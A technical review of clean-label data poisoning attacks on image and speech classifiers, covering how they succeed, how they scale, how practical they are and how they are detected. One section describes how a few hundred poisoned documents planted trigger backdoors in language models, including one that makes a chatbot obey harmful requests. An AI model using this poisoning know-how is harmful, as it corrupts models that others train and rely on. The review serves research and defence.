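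But a retailer who would be satisfied with any of the competitor's emails can pick the easiest, as Shafahi and colleagues expected a "smart attacker" to do. Even the average success rate understates the risk from such an attacker. BP's results on VGG-13 suggest that it would fail on most ordinary targets, yet it succeeded about two thirds of the time on the most vulnerable ones. An attacker with the victim's extractor may not need EPA to find them, since the attacker could rehearse BP on every candidate, and one BP attack took Xu and colleagues about 100 seconds. Success on the easiest targets therefore matters more to a defender than the average, unless something prevents the attacker from choosing.

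The revision suggests that defenders rank their own images and give the most vulnerable ones extra protection, such as manual inspection. EPA requires the true label, which a defender may not have, so the revision also proposes a score that counts how often the network predicts its most frequent label for an image, whether or not that label is correct. On the 200 aeroplanes, this score predicted BP's success somewhat less well than EPA did, with a correlation of −0.390. Both scores come from training on clean data, so a defender who suspects poisoning would first need a set of images they can trust.

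## Does the attack survive when the whole network is trained from scratch?

Bullseye Polytope (BP) nearly always fails when the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10. It succeeded in 2.33% of attempts in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, while gradient matching, an attack designed for this setting, succeeded in 26%. On TinyImageNet, however, BP succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%.

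### Why polytope attacks should fail

A polytope attack places the poisons around the target in a feature space. When the victim trains from scratch, that space forms only during training. The attacker can train a substitute on the same images and centre the target among the poisons in the substitute's feature space, but the victim's features will differ. In the benchmark's tests with frozen extractors, changing only the weights defeated most of BP's attacks.

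The victim's network can also learn to separate the poisons from the target, as it can when the victim retrains a pretrained extractor. The guarantee behind Convex Polytope (CP) still applies to the finished network, because its last layer is linear, but nothing in training keeps the target inside the poisons' convex hull. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from scratch, with dogs as poisons and birds as targets, it failed at every poison fraction they tested.

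### The benchmark and its reversal

In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images and uses a ResNet-18 as the substitute. In the TinyImageNet test, the attacker alters 250 of the 100,000 training images, and both the substitute and the victim are VGG16 networks. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps.

| Victim trained from scratch | Bullseye Polytope | Convex Polytope | Feature collision | Gradient matching |
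|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 44% | 0% | 4% | 32% |

BP succeeded in seven of 300 trials on CIFAR-10. Ordinary errors could account for about two of these successes, because a ResNet-18 trained this way misclassifies about 5% of test images and spreads those errors over nine wrong classes.

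In the TinyImageNet test, BP succeeded in 11 of only 25 trials and gradient matching in eight. A gap of three trials could easily be chance, so the benchmark does not establish that BP is the better attack on this dataset. It is harder to explain why BP works on TinyImageNet at all.

A 2026 rerun suggests that the attack survives training from scratch. *SAGE* followed the benchmark's settings and reports that BP succeeded in 30% of 20 trials on TinyImageNet when the victim used no defence. With so few trials, that is compatible with the benchmark's 44%. The rerun did not include gradient matching on this dataset, so it doesn't show which of the two attacks succeeds more often.

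Several differences between the tests might explain BP's improvement, though this is conjecture. For example, the attacker controls a larger share of the poison class in TinyImageNet, where the 250 poisons are half of the class, than in CIFAR-10, where the 500 are a tenth. With fewer clean images of the class to learn from, the network may depend more on the poisons. But feature collision and CP had the same share and still failed, so a large share is not enough by itself.

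The architecture may matter too. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers, without the shortcut connections that let signals skip layers in a ResNet. Geiping and colleagues tested BP's objective on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 78.75% of the time on a plain six-layer network but only 3.75% on a ResNet-18. However, they also allowed larger changes on the small network (32 steps, compared with 16 on the ResNet), so the architecture was not the only difference. BP's 1% success on VGG11 in the benchmark is weak evidence for or against this explanation, because the attacker had crafted those poisons on a ResNet-18.

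TinyImageNet's targets may also be easier to push into another class. The VGG16 classifies only 58.7% of test images correctly, so many targets probably lie close to a decision boundary. That should have helped gradient matching too, but its success rate was lower on TinyImageNet than on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the attacker also knew the architecture. Running BP on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 and half of the poison class altered would help distinguish between these explanations.

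### MetaPoison: simulating a little of the training

Huang and colleagues' attack, MetaPoison, does not rely on a fixed feature space. It estimates how the poisons will change the victim's weights by simulating two training steps and differentiating through them:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta T(\delta;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta T(\delta;\theta_1)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\beta\,\nabla_\delta J(\theta_2)$$

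Here $T$ is the training loss on data that include the poisons, $J$ is the loss on the target when it is labeled as the poison class, and α and β are step sizes. Both simulated steps depend on the poisons' pixels, so the chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on $\theta_2$ and, through $\theta_2$, on the target's loss.

The poisons have to move the network toward the attacker's goal at every stage of training, whatever its initial weights. MetaPoison therefore averages $J$ over 24 substitutes at different stages, from an untrained network to one that has trained for 23 epochs. After each change to the poisons, every substitute trains for another epoch, and any that finishes its schedule restarts from new random weights. Keeping the same initial weights throughout lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%.

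Two training steps are too few to make the simulated networks misclassify the target. In the crafting run that Huang and colleagues plotted, the average loss fell and then levelled off while the simulated networks still classified the target correctly. The fully trained victim networks misclassified it anyway, because small effects accumulated over thousands of steps.

For the main test, the researchers took ten targets from each of two class pairs and trained six victim networks on each set of poisons. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the class pair. Success fell mostly as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although even a single altered dog image occasionally changed a ResNet20's prediction.

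These conditions favoured the attacker somewhat. MetaPoison could shift an image's colours slightly in addition to changing pixels by 8 steps. The victims also trained without augmentation by default, though adding it lowered the success rate only slightly. In the training curves the paper shows, the ResNet20 victims reached only about 80% accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison against a ResNet-18 with a more realistic training procedure, it succeeded 42.5% of the time.

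MetaPoison can also do things that a polytope attack cannot. In a *self-concealment* attack, the poisons come from the target's own class and push the target out of it. Someone could, for example, submit altered photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them. Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is every image in the target's class. Target birds were then misclassified every time and aeroplanes 95% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success.

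The method requires a lot of computing time. Crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and Geiping and colleagues estimated that an ImageNet attack would take more than 500 GPU-days.

### Gradient matching: imitating a mislabelled image

Geiping and colleagues start from label flipping, where the attacker adds the frog photograph to the training data labelled "ship". That image would affect the victim only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights at each step. Correctly labelled ships can have the same effect if their combined gradient points the same way.

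The attacker takes a network with weights θ, already trained on clean data, and computes two gradients:

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(F(x_t;\theta),\,y_p),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The first is the gradient of the target with the wrong label, and the second is that of the $k$ poisons with their correct labels. The attacker then adjusts the poisons' pixels, within the perturbation budget, to minimise

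$$\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The gradients cover every layer of the network, whereas the polytope objectives use only feature vectors.

The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training. Matching length as well as direction lowered the success rate on a ResNet-18 from 91.25% to 61.25%, although it worked better on very narrow networks.

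#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the target's gradient with the label "ship" is $g_t=(3,4)$. Before the attacker alters the poison images, their combined gradient is $(2,-1)$. The cosine between the two gradients is $2/(5\sqrt5)\approx0.18$, so $\mathcal{B}\approx0.82$. The attacker then alters the images until their combined gradient is $(2,2)$. The cosine rises to $14/(5\sqrt8)\approx0.99$, and $\mathcal{B}$ falls to about 0.01.

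The victim also trains on clean images, including other frogs, whose combined gradient might be $(-1,-1)$. Without the attack, the total gradient is $(1,-2)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step of size 0.01 changes them by $(-0.01,\,0.02)$. This raises the target's loss under the label "ship" by about $3(-0.01)+4(0.02)=0.05$, so the model becomes less likely to classify the frog as a ship.

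With the poisons, the total gradient is $(1,1)$. The same step changes the weights by $(-0.01,-0.01)$ and the loss by about $-0.07$, so ordinary training now moves the model towards the wrong answer.

#### Why alignment is enough, and where the argument has gaps

The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Let γ be the angle between the gradients of $J$, the target's loss under the poison class, and $T$, the victim's training loss. If $C$ limits how fast the gradient of $J$ can change, a training step of size α satisfies

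$$J(\theta-\alpha\nabla T)\le J(\theta)-\alpha\,\|\nabla J\|\,\|\nabla T\|\cos\gamma+\frac{C\alpha^2}{2}\|\nabla T\|^2$$

If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the middle term lowers the target's loss. The last term accounts for curvature and depends on α squared, so for a small enough step it is smaller than the middle term, and $J$ must fall. The gradients therefore only have to point in broadly the same direction.

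This argument requires alignment with the whole training gradient throughout training, but the attacker aligns only the poisons' part of it, at one set of weights, so whether the effect carries over has to be tested. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training and found that it stayed positive, on average, in a poisoned ResNet-18, while in a clean one it started positive and then turned negative.

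Aligned gradients do not guarantee that the gradient of $J$ eventually shrinks to zero, although their proposition also states that it does. For example, with a single weight, let $T=\theta^2/2$ and $J=(\theta+1)^2/2$, and start training at $\theta=1$. The two gradients point the same way until training ends at $\theta=0$, where $J$ still has a gradient of 1. Alignment makes the wrong label more likely at each step, but it does not guarantee that the network will finally choose that label.

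#### Results on CIFAR-10

Poisons crafted on one network succeeded every time against victims trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victims used random flips and crops. Geiping and colleagues raised the second figure to 91.25% by applying random flips and crops while crafting the poisons. They also repeated the optimisation from eight random starting points and kept the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

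They compared the attacks on ten random combinations of target and poison class, training eight new victim models for each. They ran every attack except MetaPoison in their own framework, using one substitute model and data augmentation while crafting the poisons.

| Success rate, 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
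| Feature collision objective | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

Gradient matching's lead over BP is within the margin of error on the small network but very large on the ResNet. The ResNet experiments allowed pixel changes of up to 16 steps, twice the benchmark's limit.

Under the benchmark's stricter limit, Geiping and colleagues' own run had an average success rate of 29.67% over the three victim architectures, close to the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained. The attack succeeded only 8% of the time against VGG11 because the poisons were crafted on a ResNet-18. Crafting them on six networks, two of each architecture, raised success on VGG11 to 35% and the average to 40.67%.

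Later work has reproduced the attack. *SAGE* reports success rates of 75%, 95% and 100% on undefended ResNet-18s trained from scratch, with pixel limits of 8, 16 and 22 steps respectively. The 75% is well above the benchmark's 45% for the same architecture and limit. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were only 20 trials, and training details may explain the rest.

Attacking several targets at once is harder. With 1% of the images poisoned, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36.25% for four, because the poisons had to match several unrelated gradients.

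### ImageNet and a commercial training service

Gradient matching needs only one trained network and computes gradients only for the poisons and the target. This made it practical in 2020 to attack ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues used publicly available networks as substitutes and made each set of poisons in less than four GPU-hours. They then trained new networks from scratch on the full poisoned dataset.

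With 0.05% of the images poisoned and changes of at most 8 steps, the attack succeeded against a ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases, with one training run per case. It also worked on other common architectures, including MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50.

The poison fraction understates the difficulty of the attacker's task. All the poisons came from one class, which makes up only about 0.1% of ImageNet, so the attacker had altered roughly half of the images in that class. Someone who posts pictures online and hopes a data collector will find them is unlikely to control that much of a class.

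However, the attacker does not need the victim to use every poison. The attack succeeded in all five runs when the researchers randomly discarded half of the poisoned dataset before training, and in three of five when they discarded 70%.

Both teams also tested Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the architecture or training method. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images that MetaPoison had altered using a ResNet20. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the service's models labelled the target bird "dog" more than 15% of the time, averaged over 20 models, two for each of ten birds.

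Geiping and colleagues uploaded a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned and trained five models on it to test one target, a photograph of an otter. One model classified the photograph as a Labrador retriever, as the attacker intended, and all five models had that label among their five most likely. The researchers allowed changes of up to 32 steps, four times the benchmark's limit.

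These tests showed that the poisons could affect a system whose design the attacker did not know. But the success rates were low, the attacker controlled a large share of the poison class in the ImageNet test, and the tests used the service as it was in 2020.

### Speech recognition

*VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr et al., 2020) adapted BP's objective to speech recognisers trained from scratch. The attack aimed to make a recogniser transcribe one particular recording of "eight" as "nine" without altering that recording.

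Unlike an image classifier, which makes one prediction per picture, a speech recogniser makes many per word. The systems in these experiments divide a recording into short overlapping frames. A neural network estimates which *state*, or part of a word, each frame belongs to. A second model, which describes how states form words, then finds the most likely sequence. To change "eight" into "nine", the attacker must change the estimated states of several consecutive frames so that they form a plausible "nine".

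VenoMave turns this into a series of small poisoning attacks:

1. **Choose the false sequence.** The attacker uses the training recordings of "nine" to estimate how long each of its states usually lasts, and assigns a state to every frame of the target on that basis.
2. **Choose the poisons.** For each target frame, the attacker selects training frames that already belong to the desired state. If the target frame's true state is common in the training data, the attacker uses more poisons, because more clean frames will compete with them.
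3. **Adjust the poisons.** The attacker moves the mean of their feature vectors towards the target frame's vector, as in BP.

The feature space changes whenever the victim retrains, so VenoMave starts every round by training new substitutes from scratch on the current poisoned data, then adjusts the poisons. With eight substitutes, each attack took about seven rounds and 3.3 hours.

The first test used TIDIGITS, a set of recordings of spoken digits. VenoMave succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, or 86.67%. The success rate was 43.33% with one substitute instead of eight. The attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time when the victim used a different network and training settings, or when the attacker had recordings from only half of the training speakers.

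The altered audio made up only 0.17% of the training set by duration but was spread across an average of 388 recordings, about 4.5% of the total. An attacker would therefore need access to far more than 0.17% of the files.

On Speech Commands, a larger dataset with 35 words, the paper's text gives a success rate of 80%, but its table lists 11 successes in 15 attempts, or 73%. The researchers also simulated playing the target digits aloud in three rooms, which adds echoes the attacker had not prepared for. The success rate ranged from 33.33% to 73.33% and was lower in rooms with longer echoes.

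VenoMave's poisons were not always clean-label. In the altered frames, the original sound was on average about two decibels stronger than the added noise. When 23 listeners transcribed a sample of poisons from successful attacks, they wrote the original words for 87.08% of them, so about one in eight no longer matched its label. Restricting the noise to what human hearing tends to mask did not make the recordings easier to transcribe, and it halved the attack's success rate to 43.33% in the strictest setting that still worked at this poison budget.

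VenoMave shows that matching the mean can work without a frozen extractor if the attacker keeps retraining the substitutes. But its victim networks were small. Those trained on TIDIGITS had two or three hidden layers and at most about 100,000 weights. The small networks and the large changes to the audio make this result more like BP's success on Geiping and colleagues' six-layer image network than its failure on a ResNet-18.

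## Does the attack scale to large datasets?

Bullseye Polytope (BP) takes little compute, but there is little evidence that it works on large training sets without a large number of poisons. *Bullseye Polytope: A Scalable Clean-Label Poisoning Attack with Improved Transferability* calls the attack "scalable" mainly because it crafts poisons quickly. The attacker may still need more poisons as the clean data grows, and has to get them into the victim's training set.

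### The cost of crafting

Convex Polytope (CP) takes 17 hours on one GPU with five poisons and 18 substitute networks, and about 15 of those hours go to fitting the coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most of the fitting time was spent checking after each small step whether the loss had fallen and, if it had, moving the coefficients back to a valid set. CP fits one set of coefficients per substitute in every round, which makes 72,000 sets over 4,000 rounds, at roughly three quarters of a second each, while BP doesn't fit coefficients at all.

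| Setting | Rounds | CP, minutes | BP, minutes | CP's time divided by BP's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor, five poisons | 4,000 | 1,002 | 47 | 21 |
| Retrained extractor, five poisons | 1,500 | 1,180 | 15 | 79 |
| Frozen extractor, ten poisons | 800 | 603 | 7 | 86 |

The headline speed-ups of 11 and 12 times that Aghakhani and colleagues report are for BP-3x, the version with three dropout draws, which took 88 minutes with a frozen extractor and 98 with a retrained one. They also write that CP was 36 times slower than BP when the victim retrained the extractor, which does not match the 15 minutes they report for BP. The 15 minutes may be the mistake, because three draws should take at most about three times as long as one, yet 98 minutes is more than six times 15. If BP took about 33 minutes, both the factor of 36 and the time for BP-3x would fit.

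Aghakhani and colleagues also wrongly explain why CP slows down with more poisons. They write that CP solves one coefficient problem per poison, so ten poisons mean ten problems instead of five. But their formula and algorithm listing have one set of coefficients per substitute network. Going from five poisons to ten leaves the number of problems per round at 18 and doubles the number of unknowns in each. The time per round still tripled, from about 15 seconds to 45, possibly because each search needed more steps. Gradient steps converge slowly when the vectors they combine are very similar.

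Some of BP's advantage comes from the way CP's code performs the search. For one network, the squared distance that CP minimises is

$$\Big\|t-\sum_j c_j z_j\Big\|^2=t\cdot t-2\sum_j c_j\,(z_j\cdot t)+\sum_{i,j}c_i c_j\,(z_i\cdot z_j)$$

where $t$ is the target's feature vector, $z_j$ is the vector of poison $j$ and $c_j$ is its coefficient. The images do not change during the search, so a program could compute the products $z_j\cdot t$ and $z_i\cdot z_j$ once per round and then work with a handful of numbers instead of vectors with thousands of entries. Aghakhani and colleagues saw room for improvement too, for example by checking the loss less often, but kept CP's procedure unchanged to make the comparison fair. If the search took no time at all, CP would still need about 100 minutes, roughly twice as long as BP. A better implementation of CP could therefore remove much of the gap, though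 nobody appears to have published one.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 on a newer GPU. One attack took more than an hour with CP, 100 seconds with BP and 40 seconds with feature collision. On two other types of GPU, BP took 66 to 72 seconds and feature collision took 60 to 63. Xu's team needed to run thousands of attacks and left CP out of their study because it was too slow.

Speed matters more to researchers than to most attackers. An attacker with a single target can wait 17 hours for one GPU to finish. But the 450 attacks in Aghakhani and colleagues' comparison of class pairs would have taken CP about two months on one GPU, judging by its usual time per round, whereas BP-3x needed less than a week. Aghakhani and colleagues also argue that a faster attack helps researchers test defences.

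The size of the victim's training set does not directly affect any of these times, because BP's objective includes the target, the poisons and the substitutes, but none of the victim's clean images. Crafting 25 poisons takes as long for a victim with 500 images as for one with 50 million. Training the substitutes takes more compute if the attacker has to imitate a network pretrained on a huge dataset and cannot download suitable networks.

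### More clean data, the same poison fraction

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the poison fraction is a good measure of what an attacker needs. They kept the fraction at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisons rose from five to 500. They otherwise ran each attack in roughly its original setting, with about 50 trials at each size. They did not include BP in this experiment.

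| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 67% | 98% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 72% | 82% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 72% | 55% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% |

CP's success rate was 54 points higher than feature collision's on the smallest training set and 52 points lower on the largest. Two papers that each poison 1% of the data could therefore report opposite rankings of the two attacks just because their training sets differ in size.

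Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test under their benchmark's white-box conditions. CP's success rate peaked at 33% with 25 poisons and fell to 2% with 250 and 4% with 500. Feature collision's success rate was 2% with five poisons and varied between 10% and 23% with more, without a clear trend.

### More clean data, the same number of poisons

The number of poisons might be a better measure than the fraction. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not set out to test this, but two of their experiments can be combined to test it. In one, they kept the benchmark's 2,500 training images and added poisons. In the other, described above, they enlarged the training set along with the number of poisons. Some poison counts appear in both, with different amounts of clean data.

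| Poisons | Training images | Poison fraction | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 2% | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 4% | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 14% | 2% |

In every comparison, the same number of poisons succeeded less often in the larger training set. Chance could explain at least part of the small differences for 50 poisons, but the differences for 100 and 250 are too large for that. The comparison for 250 is extreme because those poisons make up the whole poison class in the smaller set, but even with 100 poisons, quadrupling the training set cut feature collision's success rate by more than half.

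Clean neighbours of the target, which Aghakhani and colleagues blamed for most of BP's failures, may explain these results. The number of these neighbours should grow roughly in proportion to the training set, so a fixed number of poisons would lose influence, while a fixed fraction would keep it, as it more or less did for feature collision. CP would do worse because it makes little use of extra poisons.

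If this account is right, BP should scale more like feature collision than like CP, because it moves all its poisons and weights them equally. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this prediction.

### Why language models gave a different result

Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisons needed can stay almost constant as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models were trained on more text, as is usual, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

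Their attack was a backdoor. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. With 250 documents the attack worked on every size of model, but with 100 it failed. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

To check that the number of poisons mattered more than their fraction of the data, Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisons had similar success rates, whatever the fraction. However, the attack needed more poisons when many were packed into each training batch. They suspect that a model has to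 take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, and that crowding the same poisons into fewer batches gives it fewer of those steps.

The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

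These results may not carry over to BP, because clean data counteracts the two kinds of attack differently. A backdoor's trigger is a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean documents gives the model almost no examples of the correct response to it. In the fine-tuning experiment, for example, the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless requests. The training data also included harmful requests that the model refused, which could have worked against the backdoor, but the researchers always kept the number of these requests equal to the number of poisons.

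BP's target is an ordinary frog photograph with no trigger, and a larger dataset contains more frogs like it. The attacker is also more restricted, since a BP attacker can only adjust pixels slightly, whereas Souly and colleagues could write anything in their documents. Under the lethal dose conjecture, the maximum number of poisons that any defence can withstand also rises in proportion to the size of the training set.

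One of the benchmark's image backdoors behaved more as the language experiments suggest. Its success rate rose from 6% to 92% as the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, with 1% of the images poisoned throughout. The number of poisons grew 100-fold, which may have mattered more than the constant fraction. But the victim networks were trained from scratch, and 500 images are too few to train a good network, so some of the rise may have other causes.

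Souly and colleagues tested what they call "a narrow subset" of possible backdoors, and they did not test whether these would survive the further training that turns a language model into a product. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened the attack.

### The largest datasets on which anyone has tested Bullseye Polytope

Researchers have tested BP on training sets of between 500 and 100,000 images. Its published results come from quite different settings:

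| Victim's training set | Poisons | Share of the training set | Share of the poison class | BP's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 CIFAR-10 images, frozen extractor with unknown weights | 5 | 1% | 10% | 42.5% |
| 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, frozen extractor with known weights | 25 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| 50,000 TinyImageNet images, frozen extractor with known weights | 250 | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained from scratch | 500 | 1% | 10% | 2.33% |
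| 100,000 TinyImageNet images, trained from scratch | 250 | 0.25% | 50% | 44% |
| 100,000 TinyImageNet images, trained from scratch (Xu and colleagues) | about 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 34% to 75% |

The two tests with known weights are the most encouraging for an attacker. Although the training set was 20 times larger in the TinyImageNet test and the poison fraction was half as large, BP succeeded every time. But TinyImageNet is larger mainly because it has more classes. The number of images per class only doubled, from 250 to 500, so the poisons had few extra neighbours from the target's own class to outweigh. The attacker also altered half of the poison class in the TinyImageNet test, compared with a tenth in the smaller test.

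The last two rows are not comparable, so they don't show that BP works better with fewer poisons. The benchmark drew its 25 targets at random, while Xu and colleagues used a few targets from one class and reported conflicting results in the two versions of their paper.

No published experiment appears to vary the amount of clean data while keeping everything else about BP the same. Nor does any appear to test BP with a frozen extractor and thousands of images per class, or on a dataset with millions of images. Gradient matching, by contrast, has succeeded on the full ImageNet collection. *SAGE*, published in 2026, still tests BP only on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. With a frozen extractor, varying the amount of clean data would take fairly little compute, since BP takes a minute or two per attack and the victim only has to train a linear classifier.

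### Can an attacker get poisons into the data?

The experiments so far assume that the attacker can add poisons to the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could do this. It covers ten large datasets, most of them collections of captioned pictures from the web. The maintainers generally publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. A picture may have changed in the meantime, and most users had no way of noticing.

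Carlini and colleagues estimated that they could have altered 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image datasets, for about $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. They did not alter any real dataset.

Researchers simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model that matches images with text. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a particular image to the wrong class they had chosen. This shows that a targeted attack without a trigger can work on a very large dataset even when only a tiny fraction of it is poisoned.

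This is still quite different from BP. Carlini and colleagues point out that poisons in uncurated data do not need to look innocent, because nobody inspects them. An attacker who can swap a picture while its caption stays the same can create a mismatched pair, which has much the same effect as label flipping. *SAGE* cites this work as evidence that clean-label attacks are practical, but the work demonstrates access to the data and an attack that did not have to keep its changes small.

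Web-scale datasets are mostly used to pretrain models, whereas BP poisons the smaller dataset on which a victim later trains a classifier. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that there has been less research on how feasible this is.

#### How much of one class could an attacker control?

Clean-label attacks such as BP need pictures from one class, which makes it harder for the attacker to get them into the dataset. If someone builds a dataset by searching the web for "ship", the attacker's share of the ship pictures depends on how many results come from sites the attacker controls.

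Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of CIFAR-10's ten class names. The most common source supplied about eight pictures on average, ranging from five for "frog" to 14 for "dog". An attacker who controlled that source would therefore usually supply slightly less than the 10% of the poison class that most BP experiments assume, and far less than the 50% in the TinyImageNet benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe 25 poisons in a class of 250 images as a large budget for a realistic attack.

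The more classes a dataset has, the smaller the share of the whole that a fixed percentage of one class makes up. With 1,000 equally large classes, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the data. Carlini and colleagues could have altered the same share of a dataset, but those pictures showed many different things, so an attacker would have to find enough of the right kind among them.

#### What the maintainers changed

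Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now include them. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to discard any picture whose hash does not match.

A strict hash check also discards pictures that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Conceptual Captions originally had 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed harmlessly. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft altered pictures that pass it. Three other large datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper had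 no hashes.

Hashes also protect only against changes made after the maintainer compiled the list. If a poison was already online by then, the maintainer would record its hash, and the poison would pass every later check. A clean-label attacker can put poisons online in advance because the pictures look normal and carry correct labels, but would have to guess which pictures the maintainer will collect.

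### Has anyone done it?

There appears to be no documented case of a targeted clean-label attack on a real system, but concern about poisoning is widespread. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 28 organisations feared it more than any other attack on machine learning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", but it bases this on research, not on known attacks.

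Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They looked for signs of one by searching two datasets for images that had changed since publication on sites that had also changed owner. In Conceptual Captions, they compared how similar the images looked and found one suspicious site, which was serving advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because millions of its sites hosted at least one changed image. They examined a sample of a few thousand sites, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

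A search like this would probably miss a clean-label attack. It would overlook poisons that were online from the start and those on sites that had kept the same owner. The similarity comparison might also miss small changes to the pixels. The victim is unlikely to notice the attack either, since a single misclassified photograph looks like an ordinary classifier mistake.

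## Can the poisons be found and removed from the training data?

Automatic filters have removed nearly all Bullseye Polytope (BP) poisons in some tests, but in others they missed many or discarded thousands of clean images. The most precise filter works only if the defender has already identified a few poisons. Human inspectors do only slightly better than random guessing at spotting clean-label poisons.

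### What people notice

A person checking the images is more likely to notice BP's poisons at its usual perturbation budget of 0.1 than at the benchmark's limit of 8 brightness steps.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how well professional annotators spot poisons. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisons from a different attack, and recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. A different three annotators inspected each set, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

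The annotators caught about 92% of the images that had only a wrong label, and 89% of those that had both a wrong label and a backdoor trigger. But when the attack left the labels correct, they missed over 86% of the poisons, compared with the 90% they would miss by flagging a tenth of the images at random. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images. At those rates, only one in seven flagged images would be a poison, compared with one in ten of all the images.

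The five attacks with correct labels were all clean-label backdoors, so the study did not test polytope attacks or feature collision. One of the five allowed changes of 16 brightness steps, which is between the benchmark's limit of 8 and BP's original limit of 25. The result therefore probably applies to BP under the benchmark's limit, but this is less certain for BP's original, noisier poisons. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and people may do better on larger ones.

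### A vote among neighbours

A polytope attack moves pictures of ships into a part of feature space where most of the other pictures are frogs. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter that looks for this mismatch:

1. Pass every training image through a feature extractor.
2. For each image, find the $k$ other images with the closest feature vectors.
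3. Let these neighbours vote with their labels, and delete the image if its own label neither wins nor ties.
4. Train on the remaining images.

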